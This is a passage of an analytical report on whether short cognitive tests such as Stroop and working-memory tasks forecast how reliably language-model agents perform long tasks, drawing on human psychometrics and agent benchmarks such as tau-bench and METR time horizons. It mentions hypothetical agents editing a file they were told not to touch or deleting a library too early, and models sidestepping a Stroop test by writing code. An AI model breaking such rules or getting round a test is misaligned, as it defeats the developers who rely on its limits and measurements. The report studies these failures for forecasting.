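The closest thing to an endurance test of goal maintenance is a Stroop task with long lists. *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan, *PNAS Nexus*) describes the task. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports the main results and includes comments from Patel.

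The researchers showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, images of lists of one to forty words and told them either to read the words or to name the colours of the letters. The colours matched the words in some lists and conflicted with them in others. Other lists were mixed, or contained neutral office words or strings such as XXXX, which have a colour but nothing to read.

GPT-4o named the colours correctly 91% of the time when given five words whose meaning conflicted with their colour, but only 1% of the time with twenty or forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped somewhat later, falling to 10% at forty words. Both models had reverted to reading the words. They named the colours of strings of X almost perfectly, so list length alone does not explain the failure.

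Patel interprets this as a lack of top-down control, a mechanism by which a rule suppresses a strong habit from the start and keeps suppressing it. He considers such control essential for following instructions during long tasks, but the experiments Dolan describes include no agent runs, so they don't test that expectation.

The same results could also arise if the part of a system that processes images favours the written word over the ink colour before any rule comes into play. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, on 23,338 Stroop images, in nearly all of which the word and the ink colour conflicted. CLIP identified the word in 99.5% of the images and the ink colour in 15.9%, when guessing among the ten colours would give about 10%. CLIP is much simpler than GPT-4o and has no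 long list to work through, so this result can't explain why GPT-4o did worse with twenty words than with five. That decline looks more like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in the running-total task, although nobody seems to have tested this by inserting wrong colour names.

Patel also mentions that some models in the study sometimes write and run a program to solve the task, and that they tend to solve it perfectly when they do. He thinks this defeats the purpose of the test, just as a person could cheat by blurring their vision until the words become unreadable. That objection is reasonable if the goal is to find out whether a model has executive control. But a developer who wants to forecast how a coding agent will perform has reason to allow the program, because the agent will have the same tools during the job. A Stroop score without tools could still help predict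 whether the agent follows a rule like the one about `rates.py`, which it has to remember when it decides what to edit, before it would run a check.

How well the score carries over to other tasks also depends on how strong the competing habit is. Patel notes that few tasks besides the Stroop task set an instruction against a response as heavily trained as reading. For `rates.py`, the competing habit is making a failing test pass. Training may have made this nearly as automatic for a coding model as reading, but the experiment can't show whether it has.

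### Control tests without images

Hou and colleagues used a text-only version of the Stroop task. Their models averaged 92.6% accuracy when the word and colour label matched and 55.5% when they conflicted, compared with 97.6% and 92.5% for people. The models answered with the word in 37.6% of the conflicting items, while people did so in 4.2%. On average, models in every family were much more distractible than people.

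The average hides a smaller gap among larger models, which developers tend to use for agents. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess over people fell to 8.9 percentage points, and only four of the nine showed it. If most large models pass a short Stroop test, their scores will barely differ and can't be used to predict which of them is more likely to break a rule at step 170.

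The other control tests in the battery gave different results for the same models. In a go/no-go task, the test-taker responds to most signals and withholds a response to the rest. People responded wrongly to 21.4% of the signals they should have ignored, while the nine larger models never did. In a flanker task, the test-taker responds to one item and ignores its neighbours. Only the 18 models that were accurate enough on the easy items were reliably more distractible than people. Hou and colleagues note that text removes the time pressure and the physical response that make these tasks hard for people. People fail at go/no-go partly because they have already started to move, so passing is little evidence that a model can resist an impulse. Like resistance to interference, control may not be a single ability in these models.

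### Large spans that went with little else

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and use it, such as by repeating a list of numbers backwards. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models exceed normal human scores on most classic working memory tasks. In a list-learning test by Hou and colleagues, models recalled 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt, against 7.2 for people. Only the people improved over repeated attempts, as one would expect if the models were copying from text that was still in their input.

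In people, working memory scores correlate with reasoning and problem solving. De Langis and colleagues found no such connection in models: those with larger capacity did not do better on other tests of executive functioning or on problem-solving benchmarks. They suspect that the models' weakness is in suppressing automatic responses and adapting when information changes, rather than in capacity. They think reasoning models may eventually compensate for this weakness, although most do not yet do so fully.

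The association could instead be missing because nearly all models score close to the top of the span test, so their scores differ too little to show a correlation. Above-human scores make this plausible but don't prove it. Either way, the span test would be useless for choosing between models.

The result also seems to conflict with Wang and Sun, who describe resistance to interference as a model's working memory capacity and conclude that this capacity is small. De Langis and colleagues use the same term but find a large capacity. Span tasks mainly require the model to hold items, whereas the key-value stream requires it to choose the current item from many outdated ones, and a model can be very good at the first and poor at the second. A developer who knows only that a model has strong working memory cannot tell whether its agent will call `parse_date` after the renaming. De Langis and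 colleagues compared the spans with other short tests and with benchmarks, but did not measure any long agent run.

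## What short cognitive tests predict in people

Psychologists have used short tests to predict people's long-term behavior for decades. An employer may have only an hour of testing to predict how an applicant will work over several years, and a clinician may have only an hour to predict whether a patient will cope at home. The tests in batteries such as *CogBattery* are adapted from tests for people, so it helps to know how well the originals predict what people do.

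### What people can do and what they usually do

The psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, in which people do the best they can, from tests of typical performance, which are meant to show what people usually do. A vocabulary test measures maximum performance, and a questionnaire about how often someone loses their keys measures typical performance.

*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2013) connects Cronbach's distinction with one that Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli drew in 1988 for performance at work. People work at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to try as hard as they can, and have to keep it up only briefly. These conditions rarely hold on an ordinary day. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' speed on a timed test with their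 speed in normal work, which checkout computers recorded. The two were only weakly related, so a manager who hired the fastest test-takers would often have missed the fastest cashiers.

The usual explanation is effort. Ability limits how fast a cashier can work, and motivation affects how close the cashier comes to that speed on a quiet afternoon. A test that makes everyone try hard measures ability but hides differences in motivation.

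A cognitive diagnostic for a language model resembles a test of maximum performance, because the model reads a short question with the rule stated next to it and has nothing else to do. The date-library job is more like the cashier's ordinary day, because the rule about `rates.py` is only one of many things the agent has to attend to.

### Tests, ratings and life outcomes

Psychologists use the term executive function for abilities such as holding on to a goal, suppressing impulses and switching between tasks. They measure it with tests like the Stroop task, or with ratings, in which a parent, a teacher or the person being assessed answers questions about everyday behaviour. Ratings and tests of the same ability often give different results. *Do Performance-Based Measures and Behavioral Ratings of Executive Functioning Complement Each Other* cites a comparison in which teachers' ratings of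 how well children suppressed impulses and switched between tasks each correlated at only 0.25 with the matching test. For working memory and planning, the correlations were not statistically significant.

Toplak, West and Stanovich concluded that tests reflect how efficiently people think, whereas ratings reflect how successfully they pursue their goals. *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life* reports this conclusion and describes another explanation. Examiners try to minimise distractions and give the person a clear structure, which removes much of what causes lapses at home or at school. A short test of a language model also removes such distractions.

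The largest direct comparison of tests with life outcomes described here is *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019). The researchers gave 522 adults 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires related to self-control, memory, risk-taking and personality. They also asked about drinking, smoking, drug use, health, income and other matters, and condensed the answers into eight outcomes. To avoid overstating the results, they fitted their forecasts on some participants and checked them on others.

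The tasks explained on average 1% of the differences between people in these outcomes, and at most 6%. The questionnaires explained 10% on average and up to 29%. These averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Adding the tasks to the questionnaires noticeably improved predictions for only one of the eight outcomes, a measure combining income and life milestones.

Part of the questionnaires' advantage may be an artefact, because the participants reported the outcomes themselves. Someone may describe themselves as impulsive because they know that they drink heavily. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem. However, it does not explain why the tasks predicted so little.

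### Why a dependable effect can rank people poorly

The Stroop effect is among the most dependable findings in psychology. Almost everyone responds more slowly when a colour word is printed in a different colour, and in one large project every laboratory that tried to reproduce the effect succeeded. That does not by itself make it a good measure of who has more self-control.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested this assumption. They gave seven well-known tasks to three groups of undergraduates, about 150 people in all, and repeated them three weeks later. Most people showed the expected effects both times, but the people with the largest effects in one session were often not those with the largest effects in the other. The measures' reliability, or consistency between sessions, ranged from 0 to 0.82 and averaged 0.45, where 1 is perfect consistency. For the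 slowdown on the Stroop task, reliability was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. It was only 0.48 and 0.44 for the extra errors, which are the nearest equivalent to what a text-based Stroop test measures in a model.

The definition of test consistency explains why this happens:

consistency = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance measures how widely scores are spread. Suppose the error variance is 100 and the average score does not change between sessions. If people differ a lot, with a variance of 400, the consistency is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. If they differ little, with a variance of 50, it is 50/(50 + 100), or 0.33, although the test is just as precise. Experimenters who want to show that an effect exists prefer tasks that affect everyone similarly, because the effect then stands out even in a small sample. But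 these tasks also make it hard to tell people apart.

In the flanker task, for example, one group's response times on the easy trials had a consistency of 0.74 and a typical error of 24 milliseconds. Their slowdown on the hard trials had a smaller typical error, 15 milliseconds, but a consistency of only 0.40. Calculating the slowdown by subtracting easy-trial times from hard-trial times removes each person's general speed, which is where people differ most.

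Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, found that tasks gave less consistent scores than questionnaires, both in earlier studies and in their own data. When 150 of their 522 adults repeated all the measures a few months later, the questionnaires had an average consistency of 0.80 and the tasks 0.45. Critics called the conclusion too hasty. They argued that tasks can also measure differences between people consistently, and that tasks and questionnaires each predict behaviour independently of the other. Enkavi's group replied that it had only compared the two kinds of measure, and that others could use its data to improve the tasks.

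### How much noise hides

Inconsistent scores weaken any correlation that involves them. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in the early twentieth century:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of test × consistency of criterion)

For example, suppose that the ability to maintain a goal correlates at 0.6 with how well people follow rules at work. The test of goal maintenance has a consistency of 0.5, and the supervisors' reports on rule-following have a consistency of 0.6. The researcher should then expect to observe

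0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6 × 0.548 = 0.33

A correlation of 0.6 means that one measure accounts for 36% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.33 means that it accounts for 11%. Someone who saw only the lower figure might dismiss a useful test. A noisy criterion lowers the correlation just as much as a noisy test does, which matters for agents because a single run is a noisy measure of how often an agent succeeds. (The formula applies to the usual correlation coefficient, so it cannot directly correct Kendall's τ.)

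Noise also increases the number of people a study needs. According to Hedge and colleagues, detecting a true correlation of 0.5 under standard assumptions takes 29 people if both measures are perfectly consistent, and 84 if both have a consistency of 0.6. Few studies of language models include that many models.

Researchers can use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. When Hedge and colleagues did this for four control tasks, the correlation between the slowdowns on the Stroop and flanker tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.25. The correlation between wrong responses in a go/no-go task and the time people need to cancel a movement already begun rose from 0.52 to 0.90. But the correlation between the Stroop slowdown and extra errors on the flanker task went from −0.14 to −0.21, whereas a single ability to control one's responses would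 produce a positive correlation. Even after the correction, the tasks did not all measure the same thing. The corrected values are estimates, and an error in either consistency figure carries over into them.

### When better measurement is not enough

Noise does not seem to be the only problem. Combining many tasks reduces noise because random errors partly cancel out. Eisenberg and colleagues combined their 129 task measures into five scores, such as speed of processing and caution, which were much more consistent than the individual measures. These scores still explained only 1% of the differences in life outcomes. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?*, a review of the evidence on self-control, likewise concludes that low consistency does not fully explain the gap between tasks and ratings, and that they assess different aspects of control.

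Eisenberg and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results in people. The tasks may measure abilities that have little to do with drinking, debt or obesity but matter for other outcomes, or the artificial setting may limit what any such task can predict. Testing a wider range of outcomes could help to decide between them. Which explanation is right matters for the date-library job, which resembles an interference test more closely than managing money resembles naming ink colours. The weak results therefore do not rule out a useful forecast of how often an agent calls a function by its old name.

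There is also evidence that redesigned tasks score individuals more consistently. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments that modified familiar tasks so that people had to process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a task combining Stroop with a similar task each gave consistent scores for individuals in under 100 trials, whereas Hedge and colleagues used 720 trials per session for their Stroop and flanker tasks.

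In *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life*, Zech, Waltmann and colleagues (2022) compared two statistical analyses of scores from 488 people with mild to moderate alcohol use disorder, who played four short games on their phones, including tests of working memory and of stopping a response. Scores on the stopping game had a consistency of 0.51 when the researchers analysed each session separately and 0.70 when they estimated both sessions together. The joint method moves each person's session scores towards that person's average, so some of the added agreement may come from the method itself. But a combined score for cognitive control correlated more strongly with reported drinking than single scores from the conventional analysis did, which suggests that the method removed some noise.

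### Where short tests do predict something

Working memory capacity has been a better predictor than the Stroop task, but *Regulating Memory Use* points out that most of the evidence comes from the laboratory, where people are told to remember as much as possible. In most everyday activities, they can choose how much to keep in mind. A cook can look at the recipe again, just as a coding agent can reopen a file, so a small capacity doesn't necessarily lead to more mistakes.

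In 2012, Unsworth and colleagues examined whether laboratory tests predict everyday lapses. Participants took the tests, and some of them kept a diary of their attention and memory failures for a week. Scores on working memory and attention control were related to the lapses they recorded. But people cannot record lapses they do not notice and may forget to write down others, as *Attentional disengagements in educational contexts* points out. Researchers who study agents have a more complete record, because a trajectory contains every edit to `rates.py`, including those the agent never mentions.

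The relationships are usually small. In *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency*, scores on questionnaires about everyday lapses typically correlate at about 0.15 with steadiness of performance on attention tasks and about 0.20 with how much people say their minds wander during the tasks.

For decades, general cognitive ability, measured by tests of reasoning and similar skills, was the standard example of a test score that predicts how well people do their jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.16, which means the scores account for less than 3% of the variation in performance between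 workers.

Researchers correct correlations between test scores and supervisors' ratings for noise in the ratings, because supervisors often rate the same worker differently. For example, if the ratings had a consistency of 0.6, a correlation of 0.16 would rise to 0.16/√0.6, or 0.21. Researchers don't correct for noise in the test, because employers have to make decisions with the test as it is.

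The most disputed correction is for range restriction. A company sees only the performance of the people it hired. If it hired those with high scores, their scores vary less than the applicants' did, and the correlation among them underestimates how useful the test was for choosing. Studies of people who were not selected by their scores need little or no correction. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, from the American research organisation HumRRO, explains that Sackett and his colleagues argued in an earlier reanalysis that the usual corrections systematically inflate the results, partly because researchers applied estimates of range restriction from one kind of study to another. The right size of the correction remains disputed, since omitting it where selection did take place makes a test look worse than it is. HumRRO adds that structured interviews, in which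 every applicant answers the same questions, may predict job performance better than ability tests do.

How well ability tests predict job performance also depends on how performance is measured. They predict how well people do on a work sample, a piece of the job done under observation, much better than they predict supervisors' ratings. The ratings are more subjective, which may explain some of the difference. But work samples also have more in common with ability tests, because both measure maximum performance.

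### What carries over to language models

Studies of people can run only a limited number of trials and sessions. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which uses data from more than 250 people tested over several days, found that consistency improves with more trials and that some measures may need more than one session. Random error is much easier to reduce for models, because a tester can give a model thousands of questions today and again tomorrow, and it will not tire or remember its earlier answers.

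However, even many more go/no-go trials could at best reveal tiny differences between the nine larger models that made no errors on that task. Repeating the same questions also does not show whether a ranking depends on their wording, so two similar tests can still rank models differently, as the latest-value tests did.

The formula for consistency applies to models as it does to people, but the spread between models depends heavily on which ones a study includes. Models with under a billion parameters differ far more from models with hundreds of billions than undergraduates differ from one another, so a test can easily rank such a mixture consistently and correlate well with agent results. However, a developer usually chooses among a few leading models, which resemble one another as the people hired by a selective company do. In the invented example of five models, the interference test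 had a τ of 0.6 with long-task results. Among the three models that completed the most long tasks, A, B and C, the test ordered two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ falls to (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

Models have no motivation in the human sense, so the usual explanation for the cashiers' two speeds does not apply to them. Their typical performance can still fall short of their maximum for other reasons. In the running-total task, for example, accuracy fell as the record grew. Developers also decide how much a model may reason before it answers. If a tester allows long reasoning and a developer limits it to save money, the test measures what the model can do with more reasoning than it gets on the job.

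Agents have no exact equivalent of ratings either. A teacher who rates a child has watched that child for months, which may be why such ratings sometimes predict better than a task. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that teachers' answers had the strongest correlation with behaviour and school results among pupils in low-income French schools, although researchers had expected them to be the worst measure. The closest counterpart for an agent is a record of its earlier jobs, but collecting one means running the agent many times, which short tests are meant to avoid.

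Models in the same family, such as the versions of Qwen3, also share much of their design and training, whereas statistical methods for studies of people usually assume that each participant is a separate case. Suppose a study includes five models from one company, which score about 90% on a Stroop test and complete half of their long tasks, and five from another, which score about 60% and complete a fifth. The correlation across the ten models will be strong even if Stroop scores don't predict which of one company's models is the better agent. It comes from the gap between the two companies, which any other difference in their training could have caused.

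## Agents run repeatedly on the same tasks

Suppose the developer runs the date-library job ten times with the same model, harness and instructions. The agent finishes correctly six times, and in the other four runs it deletes the library too early or edits `rates.py`. A demonstration using one of the six good runs would show the agent at its best, but a customer who runs the job once has about a 40% chance of a failure. Any test score meant to forecast this agent's behaviour has to be compared with its success rate over many runs, because a single run shows only whether the agent succeeded that time.

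### All eight attempts, or at least one

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced a measure that is often used in work on repeated runs. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools that change a shop's or an airline's database. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received all the information they requested.

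The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. If a task has n recorded runs and c of them succeeded, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For the date-library job, with six successes in ten runs, 15 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.33. Only 6 of the 45 pairs contain two failures, so pass@2 is 0.87. The same ten runs thus look good or bad depending on whether the developer can throw away a failed attempt.

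GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models in the 2024 experiment, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had a 61.2% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 0.612^8, or about 2%. Yao and colleagues reported just under 25%. As in Zhao's analysis of repeated runs, the extra agreement between attempts means that the agent is much better at some tasks than at others. Three invented agents with the same average show the effect:

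| How the agent's successes are distributed | One attempt | All eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 61% chance | 61% | 2% |
| It always solves a quarter of tasks and solves the rest 48% of the time | 61% | 25% |
| It always solves 61% of tasks and never solves the rest | 61% | 61% |

An agent could also get close to 25% without matching the second row, for example by succeeding 94% of the time on 40% of the tasks and 39% of the time on the rest. But the first row is inconsistent with the reported figure. Yao and colleagues also ran every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and found that success rates differed widely from task to task.

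Some of that spread can come from faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues report that other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, the agent fails every time, however capable it is, and the task looks too hard for it.

These differences limit what a cognitive diagnostic can predict, because an interference score is one number for the whole model. A developer cannot use it to determine whether the agent always, sometimes or never solves the date-library job. At best, the score predicts the agent's average success rate over many jobs.

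Yao and colleagues read 36 failed runs by GPT-4o and found that 55% involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information for the customer, often because the agent misread a complicated inventory. In 25%, the agent made the wrong kind of decision. For example, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged only one, and the shop's rules allowed only one exchange per order. In the remaining 19%, the agent only partly completed a request with several parts. A goal-maintenance test might be relevant to the second group and a state-tracking test to the third, but more than half of the failures would still have other causes.

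Yao and colleagues then deleted the written rules from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, where common sense was usually enough, but from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline, where the rules were more arbitrary. Success therefore depended much more on following written rules in the airline than in the shop, with the same model and the same kind of harness.

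Estimating even a model's average success rate takes repeated runs. The 36 failures came from a separate pass over the 115 shop tasks, in which GPT-4o succeeded 65.2% of the time, four points above its main result. GPT-4 Turbo, in second place, was only 3.5 points behind that main result. A researcher who ran each model once could easily have ranked two such models in the wrong order, and a cognitive test that ranked them correctly would then have seemed wrong.

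### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the check for errors. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

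From these runs they calculated twelve measures, which cover the four parts of reliability they distinguish. The one closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This measure gives 1 for five successes or five failures in five runs, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will average 0.2 over five runs, because chance rarely produces an even split. Low scores therefore indicate slightly less consistency than they seem to.

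Over two years of model releases, accuracy improved considerably, but the overall reliability score, which excludes safety, improved only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in all models. Across runs, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Most models coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. The newest models were better at estimating how often they would succeed and broke fewer rules, but on GAIA they were no better than earlier models at telling which of their answers were wrong.

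Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula is another reason, because it gives a perfect consistency score to a weak model that fails a hard task in all five runs. Pass^k instead measures consistent success, which is what a developer wants.

The researchers acknowledge that they used only one harness for each benchmark. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever possible. Agents in ordinary use often run at a higher temperature, so their results may vary even more.

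Reliability does not simply follow accuracy, so a cognitive test might improve on a forecast of reliability made from a general benchmark. Whether it does depends on which of the twelve measures it is meant to forecast. For example, an agent that loses count of its files may well finish a job in some runs and not in others, which would lower its outcome consistency, but there is no obvious reason why it should also cope badly with a tool that times out.

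### From short tasks to very long ones

Neither of those benchmarks varies the length of otherwise similar tasks. A March 2026 experiment varied task length across 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The researchers sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, with tasks in the longest group taking over two hours. Ten openly available models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. The results here come from the plainer harness, which lacked the other's notepad.

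On average, the models completed 76% of the short tasks on a single attempt, 60% of the medium ones, 51% of the long ones and 52% of the very long ones. The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. On a 0-to-1 scale that gives partial credit, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The time a task takes a person is therefore an imperfect measure of how many steps an agent could get wrong.

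The researchers also report that the ranking of models changes substantially between short and very long tasks. Their most striking example is GLM-4.5 Air, which came first on short tasks with 94.9% and fourth on very long tasks with 66.7%. But every percentage in that comparison is a multiple of 1/99, which suggests that it counts only one run of each of the 99 tasks in a group. A second set of figures from the same experiment, which seems to average all the runs, puts GLM-4.5 Air fourth on short tasks as well, with 91%.

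The choice of figures also affects how closely the ranking of models on short tasks matches their ranking on very long ones. With the first set, the two rankings agree on the order of 34 of the 45 pairs of models and disagree on 8, with three ties (Kendall's τ of about 0.6). With the second set, they agree on 40 pairs and disagree on 4, with one tie (τ of 0.8). Both sets cover the same models and tasks, so much of the apparent change in order between short and very long tasks was probably noise.

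In both sets of figures, short and long tasks rank models differently only when the models are of similar strength, but at least one of these differences is large. In the second set, Qwen3 30B was slightly ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on short tasks, 77% to 73%, and far behind on very long ones, 31% to 50%. The short-task results did not predict this reversal, even though the short tasks used the same tools, harness and kinds of work as the long ones. A Stroop item has much less in common with a two-hour software job, so it would be surprising if it separated such models more reliably. It is much easier to rank a trillion-parameter model above one with 8 billion parameters, but few developers need a test to do so.

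### Why the strongest models seemed to collapse most

The experiment also included a measure of how much more the results vary on long tasks than on short ones. For the four strongest models the variance more than doubled, and for most of the others it changed little or fell. The researchers call this a signature of capability. However, the variance of a result that can only be success or failure is fixed by the success rate p:

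variance = p × (1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail outcome with success probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of the tasks in the two shorter groups and 83.2% of those in the two longer groups. The formula gives variances of 0.057 and 0.140, a 2.4-fold rise, and the researchers reported 2.6. For the same reason, variance must fall for a weak model that goes from rare success to almost none. The change in variance therefore adds little to the success rates, and a cognitive test that predicted it would mostly be predicting success rates.

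The researchers also tried to detect collapse, in which an agent stops working in an orderly way. They measured how varied the agent's tool calls were within a window of five steps and recorded a "meltdown" when the variety exceeded a threshold set from short tasks. On very long tasks, meltdowns occurred in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of runs by MiniMax M2.5, two of the three strongest models. No other model exceeded 4%.

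Their explanation is that strong models attempt more ambitious plans, which they sometimes lose control of, while weak models follow simple routines and never get far enough to collapse. This is plausible, but the experiment only shows that strength and collapse occurred together in two models. It did not test the effect of changing how ambitious the plans were. Kimi K2.5 fits this explanation poorly, because it did about as well as DeepSeek V3 on very long tasks (81% against 82%) but collapsed in only 4% of runs. Some long tasks may also require a wider variety of tools, in which case the alarm would go off even when the agent was working well.

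The researchers make a similar leap when they explain why success fell so fast. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 22% of long tasks, while the compounding model r^H predicted 33%. They infer that one error makes further errors more likely. But in that model the first error ruins the task, so later errors could reduce success further only if agents often repaired the first one. The shortfall may just as well have arisen because the long tasks contained harder steps.

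For forecasting, the direction of the result matters more than its cause. If stronger models score higher on a short test, high scores will predict more completed tasks and, if the pattern holds, more collapses. A test that forecasts success well could therefore mislead a developer who cares mainly about whether an agent goes out of control in a live database.

### The 50% and the 80% horizon

The most widely cited measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate set and fits a curve that relates success to the time a skilled person needs. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve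 reaches those success rates.

METR's first estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons, from February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. By these estimates, the model would be expected to complete half of tasks that take a person 14 hours, but fail one in five that take an hour. The 50% horizon is almost 14 times the 80% horizon. This ratio would be 3.1 if the chance of failure per minute were constant, and it was four to six for the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

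The curve can also be used to estimate what a more demanding user would get. It assumes that the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, depend on the task length t and the 50% horizon h as

odds = (h / t)^b

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the two estimates for Opus 4.6 give a b of about 0.53. At 90% success the odds are 9 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 14 minutes. A developer who needs 90% reliability would therefore have to consider tasks that take minutes, although the headline figure is in hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and one broken task could distort the result.

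A curve this flat suggests that length explains only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. METR gives an example from GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third in every run, failed another third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. This is the same pattern as in τ-bench. (Six successes in six runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 61%.)

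The estimates become much less certain as horizons get longer. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two days after METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR has few very long tasks, and that the human times for many of them are guesses. The strongest models also solve most of the tasks, so few failures remain for estimating where success drops to half.

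Horizon estimates also depend on the set of tasks and on the human times. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if they were as large as the differences between the people METR timed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. The 14 minutes calculated above for 90% success is in the middle of that range, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

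Some of these problems matter more than others when checking a cognitive test against the horizons. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the models in the same order, so Kendall's τ does not change. But a new set of tasks that lengthens one model's horizon by 55% and another's by 11% can swap their order. The confidence intervals of the leading models overlap widely, so a test could have a low τ among them simply because the order of their horizons is uncertain.

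METR has tried to address the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest measurements, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The kind of judgement this requires is hard to score automatically, and most short cognitive tests don't measure it.

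### The best case and the usual case

METR runs each agent six times per task, which shows the agent's usual result under favourable conditions. The staff choose a good harness, check that the model has had enough resources to do the work, and use tasks with clear instructions and a definite right answer. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

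OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete in-house research tasks under ordinary conditions. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, compared with 23% and 13% in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The first curve for Opus 4.6 would predict about 70% for a three-hour task and 61% for a six-hour one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like OpenAI's as evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do in real work.

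That conclusion is too strong to draw from this comparison alone, since the models, tasks and scoring methods all differ. OpenAI's staff also know their own projects, while the people METR timed started each task without any background, so three hours may not represent the same amount of work for both groups. Still, the gap is in the direction we would expect if a benchmark comes closer to measuring maximum performance and daily use shows typical performance, as with the supermarket cashiers' two speeds.

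Short cognitive tests come closer to measuring a model's maximum performance than METR's tasks do, partly because of how the prompts are worded. A tester who adapts a Stroop task for language models usually rewrites the prompt until the models understand what to do, and then scores one answer per item. The coding agent's developer writes the instruction about `rates.py` once, in whatever words come to mind.

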